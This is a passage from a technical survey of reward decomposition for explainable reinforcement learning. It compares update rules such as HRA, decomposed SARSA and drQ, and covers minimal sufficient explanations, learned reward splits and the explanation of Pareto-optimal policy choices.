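Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, were also willing to give up optimality to make learning easier. Their architecture (HRA) has a separate output for each reward type. In one test, an agent collects five fruits, each at one of ten possible places on a grid. The value of a position depends on all the remaining fruits, but the value of one fruit depends only on where the agent is and whether that fruit is there. With ten outputs, one per place, the agent learned clearly better than a standard deep Q-network (DQN) of the same shape. Removing the inputs irrelevant to each output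 improved HRA further and made DQN worse.

On the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, HRA scored 25,304 points from the fixed starting position, compared with 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier algorithm. The researchers gave it substantial help by extracting the positions of objects from the screen, adding a penalty of 1,000 for touching a ghost, and splitting the task into nearly 1,800 small value functions, each for reaching one place on a map.

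Roboticists still separate rewards for this purpose. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) describes a system with one value branch for each part of a robot's reward. The system uses these branches to calculate a separate policy update for each part, then adds the updates together.

Explanation became a purpose of learning separate values in 2018, when Erwig, Fern and colleagues, in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, let programmers label each reward in their code with a type. In their example, an agent collects fruit on a grid where lightning strikes at random, with one reward type for each of eight fruits and one for lightning. The learning problem is the same as that of Russell and Zimdars, with reward types in place of subagents, so Erwig and colleagues reused the earlier SARSA-based algorithm. A year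 later, Juozapaitis and colleagues examined whether these methods learn separate values accurately enough for explanation, and found problems with both HRA and SARSA.

### Three update rules

Juozapaitis and colleagues compare HRA, decomposed SARSA and a third method, decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ). In all three, the agent adds up its separate Q-values and mostly takes the action with the highest total, with some random actions for exploration. After taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, it updates the value of every type k:

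Qₖ(s, a) ← (1 − α)Qₖ(s, a) + α[rₖ + γQₖ(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one. The methods differ only in the next action a′ they use.

| Method | Next action a′ in the update for type k |
|---|---|
| HRA | The action with the highest Qₖ(s′, a′), chosen separately for each type |
| Decomposed SARSA | The action the agent takes next, which may be a random one |
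| drQ | The action with the highest sum Σⱼ Qⱼ(s′, a′), the same for every type |

A small example without discounting shows the difference. The agent can stop and receive 12 of type Z, or continue to a second state and choose between 10 of type X and 9 of type Y. The best plan is to stop, because continuing yields at most 10. Suppose the agent explores by choosing at random 10 per cent of the time. In the second state, half of those random choices are Y, so it takes X 95 per cent of the time and Y 5 per cent. After enough learning, the three methods assign the following values to continuing.

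| Method | Type X | Type Y | Total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | 10 | 9 | 19 | Go on |
| Decomposed SARSA | 9.5 | 0.45 | 9.95 | Stop |
| drQ | 10 | 0 | 10 | Stop |

HRA adds the X reward from one future to the Y reward from another, although the agent can have only one of those futures. So the agent goes on, takes X and ends up with 10 instead of 12. More training would not help, because the HRA rule converges to these values of 10 and 9. Juozapaitis and colleagues note that a policy based on such sums can be arbitrarily bad.

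SARSA leads to the right choice here, and its numbers are correct for an agent that keeps exploring. But people usually switch exploration off once training ends. The agent would then always take X in the second state, so it would never receive the 0.45 of type Y. An explanation subtracts one action's Q-values from another's for each reward type, so it would still list a small loss of Y among the disadvantages of stopping. Exploration can also change a close decision. If X gave a reward of 12.1, going on would be better by 0.1, but SARSA would value it at 11.945 and the agent would stop.

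Juozapaitis and colleagues argue against exploring less during training as a remedy, because an explanation needs accurate values for the actions the agent rejects as well as the one it takes, and the agent can learn these values only by trying those actions. drQ avoids this problem because its update doesn't depend on which action the agent tries next, so the agent can learn values for the policy that doesn't explore, however much it explores during training.

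The drQ rule comes from research on teams of agents. *Sparse Cooperative Q-learning* (Kok and Vlassis, 2004) studied agents that must act together, such as two predators that can catch their prey only if both stand next to it and exactly one moves in. Each agent has its own reward and local value, and every local update uses the joint action with the highest sum of local values. Juozapaitis and colleagues applied this rule to reward types instead of agents.

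### What goes wrong when each type plans alone

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) show in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* that the HRA rule can make an agent do nothing. Suppose the agent can either reach one of two goals in one step or stay where it is. Each goal is worth 1 and ends the task, and the discount factor is 0.9. Under the HRA rule, staying is worth 0.9 for each goal, because the agent could still reach that goal on the next step. The total of 1.8 is higher than the 1 for reaching either goal, so the agent stays forever and earns nothing. Laroche and colleagues call such a state an *attractor*.

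Attractors also arise when the agent could eventually collect everything. For example, an agent might have three fruits in different directions, each two moves away, and a wall on the fourth side. A step towards one fruit takes the agent further from the other two, while walking into the wall leaves all three distances unchanged. Under the HRA rule, walking into the wall is worth 3γ² and a step towards a fruit is worth γ + 2γ³, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, these values are 2.43 and 2.36, so the agent walks into the wall. The same happens for any γ between 0.5 and 1.

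Laroche and colleagues tested the rules on a maze game with up to 75 fruits and two wandering ghosts. With the HRA rule and γ = 0.9, the player went to the middle of the maze and stayed until a ghost came close. Lowering γ to 0.4 made play nearly optimal, but it also made distant fruits almost worthless, so a little noise in the rewards was enough to obscure their value. Their *empathic* update, which is the same idea as drQ, uses the action with the highest total value. With this update, the player was nearly optimal at γ = 0.9 and outperformed the HRA player even when the noise in its own rewards had 100 times the variance.

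Another way to avoid attractors is to calculate each reward type's value for a policy that acts completely at random. All the values then refer to the same policy, so they add up exactly. In the worked example, going on would be worth 5 of type X and 4.5 of type Y. Van Seijen and colleagues found that this variant of HRA did better on the fruit task than the one with separate maxima. They also used random-policy values for Ms. Pac-Man, so their best-known result doesn't depend on the update rule that later papers call HRA.

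Random-policy values can still mislead an agent. If X gave a reward of 13, continuing would be worth 13 to an agent that chose well, but the random-policy value of continuing would be only 11, so an agent relying on it would stop. Laroche and colleagues give the example of a bridge, which such an agent would avoid because random steps would take it over the edge. These values are even less suitable for explanation, because they add up correctly but describe behaviour that the agent never shows.

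### Why the separate values converge

Ordinary Q-learning converges to the optimal values if the agent updates every combination of state and action infinitely often and the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace. For each combination, the rates must add up to infinity, so that the agent never stops learning too early, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that noise averages out. Rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both conditions.

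Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that drQ's separate values also converge under the same conditions. With probability 1, Qₖ(s, a) approaches the true value of type k under the optimal policy for every type, state and action, so the totals converge to the optimal Q-values. The theorem applies when the values are stored in a table, with one number for each type, state and action.

The usual convergence proof covers the totals in drQ because they follow the ordinary Q-learning update. This update is a *contraction*, meaning that if two tables of Q-values differ by at most some amount, then after an exact update they differ by at most γ times that amount. Repeated updates therefore bring every starting table to the same result. Laroche and colleagues had already shown that the totals satisfy the optimal Bellman equation when every learner sees the full state. These results for the totals don't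 show whether the value for each type is correct, since an error of +3 in one type and −3 in another would cancel.

The separate values don't contract, because a tiny change in one type's value can change which action is best for the sum. For example, suppose two tables for the second state of the worked example both give 10 for choosing X, but one gives 9.9 for choosing Y and the other gives 10.1, so they differ by 0.2. In the first table, X has the highest total, so the update gives (10, 0) for going on. In the second, Y has the highest total, so the update gives (0, 10.1). The totals are now 0.1 apart, but the separate values are about 10 apart.

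This problem goes away later in learning. Once the estimated totals are close enough to their true values, the action with the highest total no longer changes, so drQ is evaluating a fixed policy. For a fixed policy, the separate updates contract and converge to the correct values. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that a contraction exists after a finite number of updates, though not at the start.

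In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) study the joint distribution of returns across reward types, not just the averages. They find the same divide in this more general setting. They prove that the joint distribution converges for a fixed policy, but for an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected total, their proof covers only that expected total.

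The theorem of Juozapaitis and colleagues refers to "the" optimal policy, so it is unclear how it applies when several policies are optimal. If Y also gave a reward of 10, both choices in the second state would be optimal, and the correct separate values of going on would be (10, 0) under one policy and (0, 10) under the other. Small learning errors could make the agent alternate between them. Its total reward would be the same either way, but the explanation would depend on when training stopped.

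### Neural networks and continuous actions

Large problems have too many states for a table. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore combine drQ with DQN, which learns Q-values with a neural network, and call the result drDQN. Each type has its own network with parameters θₖ, though the networks can share their first layers. The agent stores its experience and trains on random samples from it. For type k, the loss is the sum over the sampled steps of

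(yₖ − Qₖ(s, a; θₖ))²

where the target is

yₖ = rₖ + γQₖ(s′, a⁺; θ′ₖ)

and a⁺ is the action with the highest total Σⱼ Qⱼ(s′, a⁺; θ′ⱼ). If s′ ends the task, the target is just rₖ. The parameters θ′ are an older copy of θ, which the algorithm refreshes from time to time so that the target doesn't move at every step. For a deep version of SARSA, one draws a⁺ from the exploring policy instead, and for HRA one picks it separately for each type.

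Searching for the best a⁺ is impractical when actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints. Actor-critic methods avoid the search by training a second network, the actor, to choose actions. MacGlashan and colleagues add reward types to such methods by having the critic output one Q-value per type, training each on its own reward, and adding them up before improving the actor. Every Q-value is trained using the actor's next action, so they all describe the same policy. They apply this to soft actor-critic (SAC), which gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions varied. The bonus is part of what the agent maximises, so it becomes an additional reward type.

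MacGlashan and colleagues' first version performed significantly worse than ordinary SAC, partly because SAC limits overestimation by training two critics and using the lower estimate. Suppose one critic predicts 8 and 2 for two reward types and the other predicts 5 and 6. Taking the lower number for each type gives 5 and 2, a total of 7, although neither critic predicts a total below 10. They instead took all the values from whichever critic had the lower total, here 8 and 2. They also adjusted the training updates so that improving the predictions for one type worsens the others less. With both changes, the method slightly outperformed SAC across eight tasks, though its scores varied more widely.

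The separate values also helped the researchers diagnose slow learning. A simulated two-legged robot had to cross obstacles, with a reward for moving forward and a penalty for falling. Early in training, its predicted reward for forward progress was close to zero, and the falling penalty dominated its decisions, so it often stood still. When the researchers set the weight on falling to 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1, the robot made more progress and learned faster.

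The Q-value for each reward type is still an average over time and chance. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) separates the predictions by time step, so that a user can see when the agent expects a reward or an event. One could combine this with a split by type. Zhang and colleagues address chance with a method that learns how the returns of different types vary together. Suppose one action gives either 10 of type X or 9 of type Y with equal probability, and another gives both or neither with equal probability. Both actions have Q-values of 5 for X and 4.5 for Y, but only the second can satisfy somebody who needs X and Y together. The method outperformed HRA on Atari games.

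### A test against exact values

Juozapaitis and colleagues checked the three update rules in Cliffworld, a grid small enough to solve exactly. The agent moves north, east, south or west, and a move into the outer wall has no effect. The reward is −10 for stepping off a cliff, 10 for a gold bar, 1 for the smaller treasure and 15 for the larger one. An episode ends at a cliff, a monster or a treasure. The best route goes around a row of cliffs and then along it to the larger treasure. The discount factor was 0.99, and the exploration rate fell from 90 per cent to 10 per cent during training.

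At intervals during training, the researchers computed the exact value, for each reward type, of the policy that the agent would follow without exploration. They then measured the average absolute difference between these values and the learned ones. For drDQN and the deep version of SARSA, the difference fell almost to zero, and both agents found the optimal route, on average over five runs. HRA's values stayed far from the exact ones, and its agent failed at the task. A version of Cliffworld with random movement errors gave similar results.

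HRA's agent reached the cell directly below the treasure and then walked into the wall beside it until the episode ended. HRA predicted about the same treasure reward for every action, but it also predicted gold for the three actions that didn't end the episode. Its value for gold is calculated as if the agent will fetch the gold next, and its value for treasure as if the agent will take the treasure next. Bumping into the wall delays a treasure of 15 by one step, which lowers its discounted value by only 0.15, so any predicted gold value above 0.15 makes the wall look better than the treasure. The cell is an attractor of the kind Laroche and colleagues describe.

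The test is strong evidence against using HRA's values as explanations, but it doesn't show that drQ is better than SARSA, whose values were also close to exact. Next to a cliff, an agent with 10 per cent exploration has a 2.5 per cent chance of stepping over the edge at random, since only one of the four moves leads there. This lowers SARSA's cliff value by about 0.25 per step, which is small compared with HRA's ten-point error for gold. SARSA's errors would be larger with more exploration or heavier penalties. Errors in the values also matter for user studies, some of which showed people values from agents trained with SARSA or HRA.

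The Cliffworld test is also weak evidence of how well neural networks learn separate values, because each network was linear and received only the agent's position, with one input per cell, so it amounted to a table. Lunar Lander is a harder simulation, and the agents there used networks with a hidden layer. drDQN and SARSA learned to land safely and HRA did not, but no exact values were available to check the separate predictions.

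## Explaining why one action was preferred

When an agent has a Q-value for each reward type, subtracting one action's Q-values from another's explains why the agent preferred one of the two in a single decision. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) groups more than 250 papers by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of events or one action, and lists reward decomposition among the methods for one action.

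### Differences by reward type

Erwig and colleagues call the list of differences a *reward difference explanation* (RDX). For actions a₁ and a₂ in state s, the entry for type k is

Δₖ = Qₖ(s, a₁) − Qₖ(s, a₂)

A positive entry is a reason to prefer a₁, and a negative entry is a reason to prefer a₂. Since the Q-values for the reward types add up to the total Q-value, the entries add up to the agent's overall preference for a₁ over a₂.

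Suppose a delivery robot with five reward types reaches a junction where it can turn left across a busy market square or right along a quiet canal.

| Reward type | Q-value of left | Q-value of right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery time | −10 | −15 | +5 |
| Customer rating | 12 | 8 | +4 |
| Battery | −3 | −4 | +1 |
| Collision risk | −9 | −3 | −6 |
| Noise | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | −12 | −15 | +3 |

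Over the rest of the trip, left is better by 3 points in total. Only the differences by reward type show that the robot gains 10 points on three types and gives up 7 on the other two, mostly in collision risk.

### The fewest reasons that suffice

Five bars are easy to read, but some agents have many more types. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention an agent for the video game Dota 2 whose reward has over ten, including kills, deaths and net worth. A *minimal sufficient explanation* (MSX) keeps only the types needed to justify the choice. It starts from the total disadvantage of the preferred action:

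d = Σ |Δₖ| over all types with Δₖ < 0

The positive part of the explanation, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of types whose differences add up to more than d. A greedy procedure finds it by adding the positive differences from largest to smallest until the sum exceeds d. This always gives a smallest set, because no other set of the same size has a larger sum.

For the robot, d is 6 + 1 = 7. Delivery time alone gives 5, which is less than 7. Adding the customer rating gives 9, so MSX⁺ consists of delivery time and customer rating. If two types have equal differences, several sets may qualify, and Juozapaitis and colleagues then choose between them using a fixed order of the types.

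They also added a negative part, MSX⁻, to show why the explanation needs every reason in MSX⁺. One removes the smallest reason from MSX⁺ and adds up the rest:

v = Σ Δₖ over MSX⁺ − the smallest Δₖ in MSX⁺

MSX⁻ is the smallest set of disadvantages whose total size exceeds v. Here v is 9 − 4 = 5, and collision risk is 6, so the set contains only collision risk. Faster delivery or a better rating alone would not have outweighed that risk. The resulting explanation, which uses three of the five reward types, is that the robot turned left to arrive sooner and please the customer, despite a higher risk of collision.

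The reasons in MSX⁺ are necessary only within that set. If the battery difference were +4 instead of +1, MSX⁺ would still contain two reward types, but the robot would turn left even without the difference in customer rating, because the battery difference could replace it.

When the preferred action has no disadvantages, both parts are empty. (Read literally, the formula would still require one reason, since an empty set adds up to 0 and 0 is not more than 0. Juozapaitis and colleagues nevertheless treat the explanation as empty.)

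Erwig and colleagues measured how much shorter the MSX is in their fruit-and-lightning game, which has nine reward types. In one state, moving right had disadvantages of 0.20 compared with moving up, and three fruits with a combined advantage of 0.22 outweighed them. Moving right had disadvantages of about 0.12 compared with moving left, and a single fruit worth 0.14 outweighed them. Over all pairs of actions under an optimal policy, one reward type was enough in the vast majority of cases. But the game probably favours short explanations, because each fruit is its own reward type and a single step often matters mainly for the nearest fruit.

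Khan, Poupart and Black proposed an older kind of minimal explanation in 2009. It tends to be longer than an MSX because it has to prove that the best action beats all the others at once, even if every reason left out takes its worst possible value. An MSX compares only two actions and uses the values the agent predicted. A robot with four possible moves therefore needs three MSXs to justify one of them, and each may give different reasons.

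### Dominance and reversible choices

An RDX compares two value vectors, so Pareto dominance applies to it directly. In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) describe reward decomposition as turning a single-objective problem into a multi-objective one and explaining the difference between two actions as a trade-off.

If an RDX has no negative entry and at least one positive one, the value vector of the preferred action dominates that of the alternative. The preferred action is then better than the alternative for anyone who gives every reward type a positive weight. But the comparison covers only these two actions, each followed by the same policy. A different policy might still dominate both options.

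If there is a negative entry, some set of positive weights does reverse the choice. With a weight wₖ on each type, the preference for a₁ becomes Σₖ wₖΔₖ. All the robot's weights are currently 1. If the weight on collision risk changes to w, the preference for left is

5 + 4 + 1 − 1 − 6w = 9 − 6w

which is negative when w is above 1.5. One can calculate such a threshold for each type while leaving the other weights at 1.

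| Reward type | Difference | Weight that makes right better |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery time | +5 | below 0.4 |
| Customer rating | +4 | below 0.25 |
| Battery | +1 | none |
| Collision risk | −6 | above 1.5 |
| Noise | −1 | above 4 |

Unlike the MSX, these thresholds show how much the reward weights can change before a different action becomes preferable. A manager who considers collisions twice as serious as the designer did should want the robot to turn right, while one who considers noise twice as serious should still accept the left turn.

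The thresholds hold only if the robot's later behaviour stays the same. At a collision weight of 1.6, the right turn scores 0.6 points higher under the old Q-values. But a robot retrained with this weight might learn to cross the square slowly. If crossing slowly halved the extra collision risk to −3 and cut the gain in delivery time to +3, left would lead by 3 + 4 + 1 − 1 − 1.6 × 3 = 2.2 points, and the retrained robot would turn left. An RDX can therefore show that someone with other priorities would want this robot to turn the other way, but not what a robot trained with those priorities would do.

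### When the parts don't add up

All this arithmetic relies on a weighted sum. Under a non-linear utility function, the entries of an RDX no longer add up to the amount by which one action is preferred.

Suppose a robot's utility is the smaller of two values, parcels delivered and charge left, and it has to choose between an action worth (6, 4) and one worth (3, 9). The utilities are 4 and 3, so the robot should choose the first action. However, the differences between the two actions, +3 parcels and −5 units of charge, add up to −2, which seems to favour the second.

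An explanation could report how much each difference contributes to the utility gain of 1, but the contributions depend on the order in which the changes are made. If we start from (3, 9) and change the parcels first, utility rises from 3 to 6, and changing the charge then lowers it to 4. The parcels contribute +3 and the charge −2. If we change the charge first, utility stays at 3, and changing the parcels then raises it to 4, so the parcels contribute +1 and the charge 0. Both pairs of contributions sum to 1, and the utility function gives no reason to prefer either.

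The two differences are still correct predictions, and a bar chart of them can be useful. But one can't derive an MSX from them, because an MSX relies on each point of advantage cancelling one point of disadvantage. Under ESR, the average values may not even show which action is better.

### Wrong predictions and wrong priorities

In the vase example of Hayes and colleagues, a critic could blame either the robot's predictions or its priorities. An engineer could test the predicted 0.5 per cent rise in the chance of bumping into the dog by simulating many swerves. If the robot bumps into the dog only one extra time in 10,000 swerves, its value estimate is wrong and it needs more or better training. If it does so about 50 extra times, the prediction was right, and an owner who would still rather save the vase disagrees with the utility function. More training with the same function would not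 help.

The example is clear because it gives the risk as a probability. An RDX is measured in reward points, which combine an event's probability with its penalty. Leaving discounting aside, the robot's −6 for collision risk could mean an extra 6 per cent chance of a crash with a 100-point penalty, or an extra 0.6 per cent chance of one with a 1,000-point penalty. A critic would need to know which, since the first figure might be an obvious overestimate and the second quite plausible. Dividing by the penalty recovers the probability if a type has a single fixed penalty, but not if it covers both scratches and serious crashes.

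An RDX correctly explains how the agent chose, even when the agent's predictions are wrong. The agent added up its estimates for each action and took the action with the highest total, so the differences always add up to its actual preference. The chart alone can't show whether a left turn really is six points more dangerous.

### Faults in Lunar Lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues used these explanations to look for faults in agents that play Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. At each step the agent can fire its main, left or right engine, or none of them. The researchers divided the reward into eight types. Four are a penalty of 100 for crashing, a bonus of 100 for landing safely, and separate penalties for fuel used by the main and side engines. The other four are *shaping rewards*, which designers add to guide learning, and are based on the craft's angle,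 contact between its legs and the ground, distance from the pad, and speed.

The researchers were surprised that shaping rewards almost entirely governed the decisions of the two successful agents, drDQN and SARSA. In one state near the pad, where they expected the danger of crashing to matter most, the MSX for firing the main engine consisted mainly of the shaping rewards for speed and distance, and the crash penalty hardly counted. They warn that a designer ultimately wants the agent to earn the real reward, and they know of no way to notice such a pattern without these explanations.

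An RDX changes only one action and assumes that the agent follows its usual policy afterwards. A competent agent that fails to fire its engine once can usually correct the mistake a moment later and still land, so the predicted crash penalty is nearly the same for both actions. A small difference in crash penalty therefore doesn't show that the penalty had little effect on the policy as a whole. The finding shows only that the shaping rewards decide between actions at single steps. This is still useful to a designer, because a badly chosen shaping reward could change many such decisions.

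The unsuccessful HRA agent flew out of the frame or toppled over. Shortly before one crash, it preferred firing no engine to firing the main one, according to the RDX because of lower penalties for fuel, speed and instability. Juozapaitis and colleagues conclude that the agent ended its flight quickly to avoid further penalties. HRA's values are poor predictions of what will happen, but the agent added them up to choose its actions, so they could still reveal why it crashed.

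HRA also predicted a huge positive total for the speed type, which is impossible because that type gives only negative rewards. The researchers traced this error to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the network's parameters. Its adaptive step sizes can produce slightly positive estimates early in training, and later updates amplify the error by using these estimates as targets. The error is easy to spot when each type has its own Q-value, but negative estimates for other types could have hidden it in a single combined Q-value.

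Specialists carried out these case studies on their own agents. The studies show that an expert can find real faults this way, but not how often this happens or whether anyone else could do it.

### Types that a designer chooses

An explanation can only include reward types that someone has defined. Suppose the delivery robot's designer had combined delivery time and collision risk into one type called "trip quality". The difference for this type would be 5 − 6 = −1. The disadvantages would add up to 2, and the customer rating, at +4, would outweigh them on its own. The robot would appear to have turned left to please the customer, with only small disadvantages. Its policy and total Q-values would be the same, but the explanation would no longer show the −6 for collision risk.

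Dividing types more finely has the opposite effect. If the designer split delivery time into two stages worth +2.5 each, MSX⁺ would need three types instead of two (4 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 9). The length of an MSX therefore depends partly on how the designer divided the reward, so one can't use it to compare how complicated two agents' reasons are.

Designers often already have natural reward types in mind, because writing a reward function means thinking about what should earn reward. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses two types, colour and shape, for a robot arm that should pick up cubes in a set order of colours. Each action in this system is "pick up the object at this point in the image" rather than a single movement such as "move left". If several objects lie to the left of the gripper, explaining a single movement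 would not reveal which object the robot is trying to reach.

In one scene the robot chose a blue cube over a red one. The blue cube had a value of 0.557 for colour and 0.516 for shape, and the red cube had 0.017 and 0.745. The differences are +0.540 for colour and −0.229 for shape, so colour decided the choice. The difference in shape values is puzzling because both objects are cubes. It might reflect what the robot expects to pick up later, or it might be an estimation error, so the numbers may not mean what the name "shape" suggests.

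Lu and colleagues passed these values to a language model so that users could ask about them in ordinary language. Two of the four differences in their example prompt were wrong. The prompt listed −0.279 instead of −0.229 for the red cube, and −0.09 instead of +0.09 for the shape of a second blue cube. With that wrong sign, the RDX would favour the cube the robot rejected. Comparing the sum of the entries with the difference in total value would have caught both mistakes.

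### Types that an agent learns

Sometimes only the total reward is available, and an algorithm has to find the types. This is difficult because countless splits add up to the right total. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RD2*, illustrate this with a small game, Monster-Treasure, in which the agent earns 2 points for finding the treasure and loses 2 for running into a monster. An algorithm could split the total r into r/2 and r/2, or into r and 0. It could also add any function of the agent's position to one part and subtract it from the other. An RDX based on the equal split would consist of two identical bars, while one based on an arbitrary function could show large trade-offs unrelated to monsters or treasure.

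A learning algorithm therefore needs a further criterion. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (Grimm and Singh, 2019) requires that an agent can collect each reward without collecting the others, and that no reward is zero everywhere. According to Lin and colleagues, this method works only if the environment can be reset to any state.

*Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents agents that split the reward into parts to learn faster. They outperformed Rainbow, a strong version of DQN, on the Atari games tested. Three parts worked better than two on games with complicated rules, such as Seaquest, while two did as well or better on simpler games. But a split that speeds up training is not necessarily one that a person would recognise.

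In RD2, each part of the reward should depend on as little of the state as possible, and on something the other parts don't. For each part, a network learns a *mask* that lets some features of the state through and blocks the rest, and predicts that part of the reward from what remains. Training penalises predictions that don't add up to the total reward, masks that let through many features, and masks that overlap too much.

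In Monster-Treasure, RD2 was given only the total reward and still separated the two rewards. When the agent found the treasure and hit the monster at the same moment, the total was 0, and RD2 predicted 1.92 for the treasure and −1.84 for the monster. When nothing happened, the total was also 0, and it predicted 0.11 and −0.15. However, the researchers had supplied the coordinates of every object. In Atari games, where the network had to work from images, the separation was less clean.

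| Event | Reward | Part 1 | Part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpNDown: jumping on a car | 2 | 1.68 | 0.34 |
| UpNDown: reaching a flag | 3 | 0.13 | 2.85 |
| Gopher: filling a hole | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Gopher: catching the gopher | 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.61 |

In the last example, about a quarter of the predicted reward for catching the gopher went to the part that otherwise represents filling holes. An explanation based on this split would credit hole-filling with points that come from catching the gopher.

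The criterion also can't separate reward types that depend on the same features. If the delivery robot's battery use and noise both depend only on its speed, their masks would be identical, which RD2's definition rules out. RD2 would have to merge the two or split the reward some other way, although a neighbour and a fleet manager would want to see battery use and noise separately. RD2 doesn't name its parts either, so somebody has to watch the game and work out that one part is about flags and the other about cars.

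### What in the scene the value depends on

Even a well-chosen reward type doesn't show which part of the state led to the prediction. The robot's −6 for collision risk could come from pedestrians, a tram or a parked van. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) address this in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. They use masks similar to those in RD2 and display them as highlighted areas of the screen.

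They first tried an ordinary *saliency map*, which highlights the pixels that most affect a network's output. In Gopher, the map for the Q-value of filling holes highlighted the scoreboard. The score changes because the agent has earned a reward, so the map showed an effect of the reward rather than a cause. Their main method, R-Mask, learns what each part of the reward depends on and is trained to ignore features that a designer has marked as irrelevant, such as the score.

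To test whether the highlighted areas affect the agent's choices, they showed it only those areas and counted how often it chose the same action as with the full screen. The simpler version in the table has no penalty for large or overlapping masks.

| Game and method | Share of state kept | Same action |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher, R-Mask | 11% | 84.6% |
| Gopher, simpler version | 49% | 79.9% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, R-Mask | 44% | 65.8% |
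| Ms. Pac-Man, simpler version | 93% | 88.2% |

In Gopher, the smaller masks were also more faithful. In Ms. Pac-Man, R-Mask left out information that affected about a third of the agent's decisions. The simpler version was more faithful, but it highlighted nearly everything and so explained very little.

A variant called Q-Mask avoids the mismatch by showing the agent only the masked state, both in training and in play, so it can't rely on anything outside the mask. But in Ms. Pac-Man the mask kept less than 0.1 per cent of the state, and the agent's score fell to 19.8, compared with 27.9 for R-Mask.

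Lu and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty in Ms. Pac-Man to rewards that depend on each other. An energy pill earns 1 point, but it also lets the player eat ghosts for 5 points each. This can make an RDX confusing even when all its values are correct. The main benefit of heading for a pill would appear under "ghosts", because reward types show what the agent earns points for, not which action made those points possible.

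As with RD2, the researchers had to identify each learned part of the reward by hand. They suggest that language models could describe the parts.

### Types that a language model writes

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to find reward types in the code of an existing reward function. The model receives the code and a description of the system, then writes a new function that returns each component separately, along with a list of names. If the new code crashes, a second model suggests corrections. *TalkToAgent* then runs a simulation from the current state and adds up the rewards by component and time step. The method requires a simulator but no retraining of the agent.

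The test system has four connected water tanks and two pumps. The agent must keep the water in the two lower tanks, h₁ and h₂, at set levels. When a user asked what the agent was trying to achieve at a certain moment, the model's explanation was that the agent was mainly correcting the level of h₂, even though this took somewhat more "control effort", and would balance all its objectives later.

TalkToAgent can also compare courses of action that differ for more than one step. A user can ask what would happen if a pump ran at a fixed voltage for 200 seconds (ten steps) and compare the rewards with those of the agent's own policy. This avoids the weakness of the Lunar Lander example, in which the agent could immediately correct a single different action. However, the answer then covers the whole manoeuvre and may not explain the first action.

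Kim and colleagues tested the system with 90 questions. With GPT-4.1, it chose the right kind of explanation for about 97 per cent of them. They also tested whether it could write alternative control policies. Neither test measured whether the model splits rewards correctly. Part of that would be easy to check, because the components should add up to the original reward at every step.

The tank reward is also an easy case, because its formula is a sum of three terms, one for each tank level and one for the pumps. Other reward functions multiply their terms. In the search model that Verma trained, the bonus for economy was multiplied by how correct the answer was. A language model could label that product "economy", and the components would still sum to the total reward, but a low value might mean either a wasteful search or a wrong answer.

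A reward term's name can mislead even when the reward is split correctly. The paper and the model both use the name "control effort" for the third term in the tank reward, which penalises changes in pump voltage from one step to the next, so a pump running steadily at full power incurs no penalty from it. An operator who read that the agent was saving control effort might expect a lower electricity bill, when the agent was only avoiding sudden changes in voltage.

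## Explaining a choice among Pareto-optimal policies

An RDX can explain why the delivery robot turned left at a junction, but not why the owner should run this policy rather than one that balances parcels and charge differently. Someone choosing a policy has to compare behaviour over whole shifts, often without knowing which weights to use.

A list of value vectors, the obvious thing to show this person, can be long. Mone and colleagues worked with 80 policies for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and 160 for Hopper. Value vectors also don't show how a policy earns its returns. *Navigating Trade-offs* (Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two water management policies with similar expected returns but very different risks of disaster. Similarly, of two delivery policies worth (6, 4), one might deliver six parcels on every shift, while the other delivers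 twelve on one shift and none on the next.

### Neighbours that behave differently

Mone and colleagues built a version of Deep Sea Treasure with treasures on both sides of the submarine's starting point. Some neighboring policies on the Pareto front take the submarine in opposite directions. The two objectives, treasure and time, don't measure direction, which would matter a great deal if the waters on the left belonged to a hostile country.

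To find such pairs automatically, the method records 50 runs of each policy and trains a neural network to compress every run into three numbers, so that similar runs get similar numbers. The average over a policy's runs represents its behaviour. A score called *continuity* measures how often policies that are close on the front also behave similarly, and *trustworthiness* measures how often policies that behave similarly are also close on the front. On the two-sided treasure map, the scores were 0.47 and 0.51, about what a random arrangement would give. On a map where behaviour changes gradually along the front, both were close to 1.

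Both scores were also high for HalfCheetah (0.99) and Hopper (about 0.95), but there can be exceptions to a high average. Hopper's policies 50 and 51 are neighbours on the front, yet in videos policy 50 lunges forward with large, abrupt movements while policy 51 stays more upright and moves smoothly. The researchers found this pair by plotting the distance in returns against the distance in behaviour for each pair of neighbours. A pair they picked out for HalfCheetah looked almost the same. The method can only be used to find candidate pairs to inspect, and someone who knows the application has to decide whether the difference matters and perhaps add an objective for it.

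### Grouping policies

Osika and colleagues shorten the list by grouping policies that are similar in both returns and behaviour. They represent each policy's behaviour by five important states, where a state's importance is the gap between its best and worst Q-values:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

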